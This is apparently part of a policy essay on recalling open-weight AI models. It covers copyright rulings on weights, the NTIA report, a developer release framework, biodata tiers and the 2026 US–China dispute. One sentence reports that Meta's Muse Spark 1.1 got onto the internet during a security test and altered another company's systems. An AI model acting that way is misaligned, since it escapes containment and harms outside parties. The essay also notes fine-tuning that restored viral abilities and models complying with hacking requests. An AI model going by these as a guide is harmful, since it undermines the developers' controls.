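In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs from its face-recognition system and any models built from them, and to direct third parties holding copies to do the same. Directing third parties can work when they are a few suppliers with contracts. Companies under FTC orders usually also have to file compliance reports, which give the agency a sworn account of what the company deleted, but these can't account for copies the company doesn't know about.

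### Whether weights contain copies

Copyright law could give owners a stronger claim over published weights, but only if the weights contain copies of protected works. In November 2025, two European courts considered this question within a week of each other and reached different conclusions.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the High Court in London considered whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability AI had unlawfully imported the finished model. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the relevant law, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce the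 photographs.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce when given simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November, a Munich court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying, even though the text existed only as numerical values spread across the weights. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover such memorisation.

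The two rulings differ partly because GEMA showed that specific lyrics came out almost unchanged, while Getty's claim did not depend on recovering its photographs from the weights. An English court might treat a model differently if someone could extract a near-perfect photograph from it. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when it was issued, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

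If the Munich court is right, every mirror of a model that has memorised a song contains an unlawful copy of that song. The copyright owner could then send each host a copyright notice, the kind of complaint that X acted on within about a day in Li and colleagues' audit. German copyright law also lets owners demand the destruction or recall of unlawful copies. By the court's reasoning, filtering the model's answers would not be enough, because the copy would still be in the weights.

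However, the Munich case involved models that OpenAI runs on its own servers, where it can retrain or replace them. Millions of people have downloaded Stable Diffusion, and the English court found no copy in that model to remove. Even a victory for Getty on appeal would mainly help it act against identifiable companies that import, sell or host the weights.

### The NTIA report and the case for monitoring

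Governments and developers can also set policies on which models to release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, concluded in a July 2024 report on open weights that nobody could feasibly reverse their release. Yet it recommended against restricting them at the time. The NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to restrict future models.

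The two positions are consistent if monitoring is meant to inform decisions about the next model. Watching how people use one generation of open weights provides information that no laboratory test can, and the government can use it before the next generation comes out. The NTIA also expected benefits in the meantime, such as outside audits, safety research and defensive tools that let companies analyse sensitive data without sending it to a supplier.

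This approach works only if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough to be noticed in an earlier, less harmful model. If one release is much more dangerous than those before it, the evidence will appear only after people have the model. The NTIA's evidence is also dated. The agency found that no model then available gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. A year later, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology.

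The report includes an early example of how quickly users can change a model's abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that, less than a month after the release of the genome model Evo, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The Center called the developers' decision to leave out such abilities "far from final".

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

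In November 2026 the consultancy Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues for deciding when to release open weights. The NTIA had mostly asked what governments should watch for, while Tse and colleagues describe what developers should do before release. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

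A developer should assume a capable attacker when it judges an open-weight model, for two main reasons. It cannot choose or monitor the settings in which people use the model, and releasing the weights exposes the model to everyone at once, from ordinary users with published tricks to well-funded teams that can retrain it. By contrast, the developer can judge a hosted model as its provider intends to run it.

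An illustrative calculation shows why the threshold has to be lower. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use a model for serious harm. If safeguards stop 95 of them on a hosted version but only 20 on an open version, then five people get through on the hosted version and 80 on the open one. For the open version to do as little damage, it would have to be so much less capable that it was useful to only five of those 80 people. Tse and colleagues do not quantify how much lower the threshold should be, which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

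The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm. A model that helps people find software flaws is less dangerous where companies install fixes quickly, and one that helps design a virus is less dangerous where firms that make DNA check their orders. A developer combines these judgements to place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green (broadly acceptable) | Publishes the weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning |
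| Yellow (tolerable with safeguards) | Limits the release, for example to vetted researchers or a hosted service, or widens access in stages |
| Red (unacceptable) | Suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Under a general framework for AI models, a developer can keep a yellow model available by checking users' identities and screening their requests, but it can do neither once the weights are published. A staged release therefore makes sense for a yellow model only if tests between stages can move it into the green zone or stop the final stage. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai published the full weights on the date it had announced two weeks earlier.

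A published model can also move into the red zone without changing. Attackers may find a better way to fine-tune it, or a later experiment may reveal an ability that the first tests missed. Tse and colleagues accept that the developer cannot reverse the release at that point and must turn to "ecosystem-level responses". Hosting sites and cloud companies can remove copies, verify customers' identities and look for derivatives. Developers can share warnings and help investigate incidents. Fingerprints hidden in the weights may help trace a derivative to its source, although determined users can remove them. Governments and companies can also strengthen the defences of likely targets.

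These measures reduce the damage or make the model harder to get, but none restores the situation before release. They also depend on people who had no say in the decision to release it. A hospital might need to replace vulnerable software within weeks because a company in another country misjudged a model.

Z.ai's support for lower thresholds is significant because the company is known for publishing weights. But the framework is voluntary, and each developer applies it to its own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose a common system of tiers in which developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. They also warn against relying on licences, citing reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence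 prohibited it.

Tse and colleagues leave the risk of humans losing control of a model out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase it. The NTIA was less sure and warned that misuse of open models could make it harder for people to control very capable systems. A developer that follows the framework would have to assess this risk separately.

### Tiers for biological data

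Developers can also control access to the data that would give a model a dangerous ability. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed sorting biological datasets into five biosecurity data levels, modeled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open. Controls would become stricter for the small share that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements linking genetic changes in a virus to how easily it spreads.

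Maiwald and colleagues could easily fine-tune a protein model to restore its missing knowledge of viruses because the sequences they needed were public. Fine-tuning would be much harder if an attacker had to repeat years of laboratory work to get the data. Researchers could analyze the most hazardous data inside a secure computer system without downloading a copy, so the system's operator could still end their access.

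Tiers have little effect on data that anyone can already download. They are most useful for unpublished experiments, so someone has to assign a level before the first paper or dataset comes out. The controls also need to cover models, because if a team trained a model on restricted measurements and published the weights, other people might be able to recover much of the protected information.

Critics can reasonably object to restricting data because scientists often find unforeseen uses for it and need to share it quickly during outbreaks. A laboratory in a poorer country might also wait weeks for permission that a famous university gets in a day. Restricting only a small share of data limits these problems, and a committee can release a dataset later if it proves harmless.

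### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) traces the June suspension of Anthropic's hosted models to an export control. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Khawam argues that, for published weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

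The government faced this harder problem with open weights from China. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing.

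The argument became more urgent in July, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on Kimi K3. The article also lists measures officials had floated, including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use and warning letters from financial regulators.

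Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for limits that do not depend on recalling released models. The government would test Chinese models and publish the results, develop standards, and then bar American companies from hosting models that fail. The article cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams. It also cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that another DeepSeek model was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

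The argument is strongest where the model could harm its users. A bank that unknowingly builds on a model with hidden flaws would probably stop if the government warned it, and its customers would be safer even if no copies were deleted. The article accepts that no prohibition can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary.

It suggests the government's 2024 action against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky as one precedent. But the government stopped Kaspersky from updating its software in the United States as well as selling it. Antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates, whereas downloaded weights keep working without them.

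The same article shows how much timing matters. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues against prohibiting open weights. It initially had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and more than 270 had joined by the time Microsoft stopped accepting signatures. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, that defenders need models of similar ability, and that if everybody relied on a few closed models, one break-in or failure could affect them all.

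Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems supports the point about defence. Uren reports that the company used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, while keeping the sensitive records on its own machines. A ban that American companies obeyed would have prevented Hugging Face from using the model.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the companies behind the letter have a commercial interest in open models. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but the letter contains no measurements of whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The answer may also vary by field, since a software company can fix a flaw in days but a country needs much longer to develop and distribute a vaccine.

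Anthropic made this objection in its reply to the letter. It also rejected a ban on American businesses using open models, arguing that legitimate businesses are not the most likely attackers. It called instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures mostly take effect before a model's weights are public. They would also help Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. The Decoder relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban and OpenAI signed the letter.

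### Enforcing a ban

Opponents of a ban often say it would be impossible to enforce because weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that governments ban many things that some people still obtain. Most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would leave dangerous models available mainly on illegal markets like those that now sell stolen credit cards.

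The cases of withdrawn and leaked models support part of this argument. Civitai's ban made models of real people harder to find, but LLaMA continued to circulate by torrent after Meta's takedown notices.

A ban on renting out computing power would have more effect on large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed processors costing at least $200,000, so few people could run Kimi K3 at home. A ban could therefore stop many casual users, but it could miss the attackers who worry governments most. A criminal group might still rent servers abroad or use a smaller model, and a foreign government would have its own computers.

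The model's licence also binds large American hosts. The *Test, Standardize, Restrict* article reports that a company with annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3 as a service. This gives Moonshot some control over the largest hosts, but none over anyone who ignores the licence.

The article *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes letting every model into the American market once it has passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If later testing revealed a flaw, the government could withdraw the model. Withdrawal could end nearly all use of a hosted model, but for open weights it would amount to takedowns, so the first tests would have to be much more reliable.

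According to MacCarthy, the administration's voluntary programme for reviewing models before release appears to leave out open weights. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so that version might not be reviewed. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest removing an open model's safeguards before testing it. This would address the objection that such testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

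### The position in late 2026

By October the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Washington's response consisted of limits on official purchases, technical measures by American companies against distillation, and support for American open models. The Decoder's account of the *New York Times* report suggests that the White House preferred to ban particular models on security grounds.

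Adding a company to the Entity List restricts what Americans can export to it but does not remove the models it has published, which anyone can still download. The United States had already listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, when the company published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

China could stop new releases more easily, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. Uren cites reports from July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. He expects Chinese officials to become less comfortable with such releases as the models get better at hacking. Like the American proposals, these restrictions would not affect weights that people outside China already have.

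Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, with immediate effect. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to several countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese models, but people who have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can keep using them.
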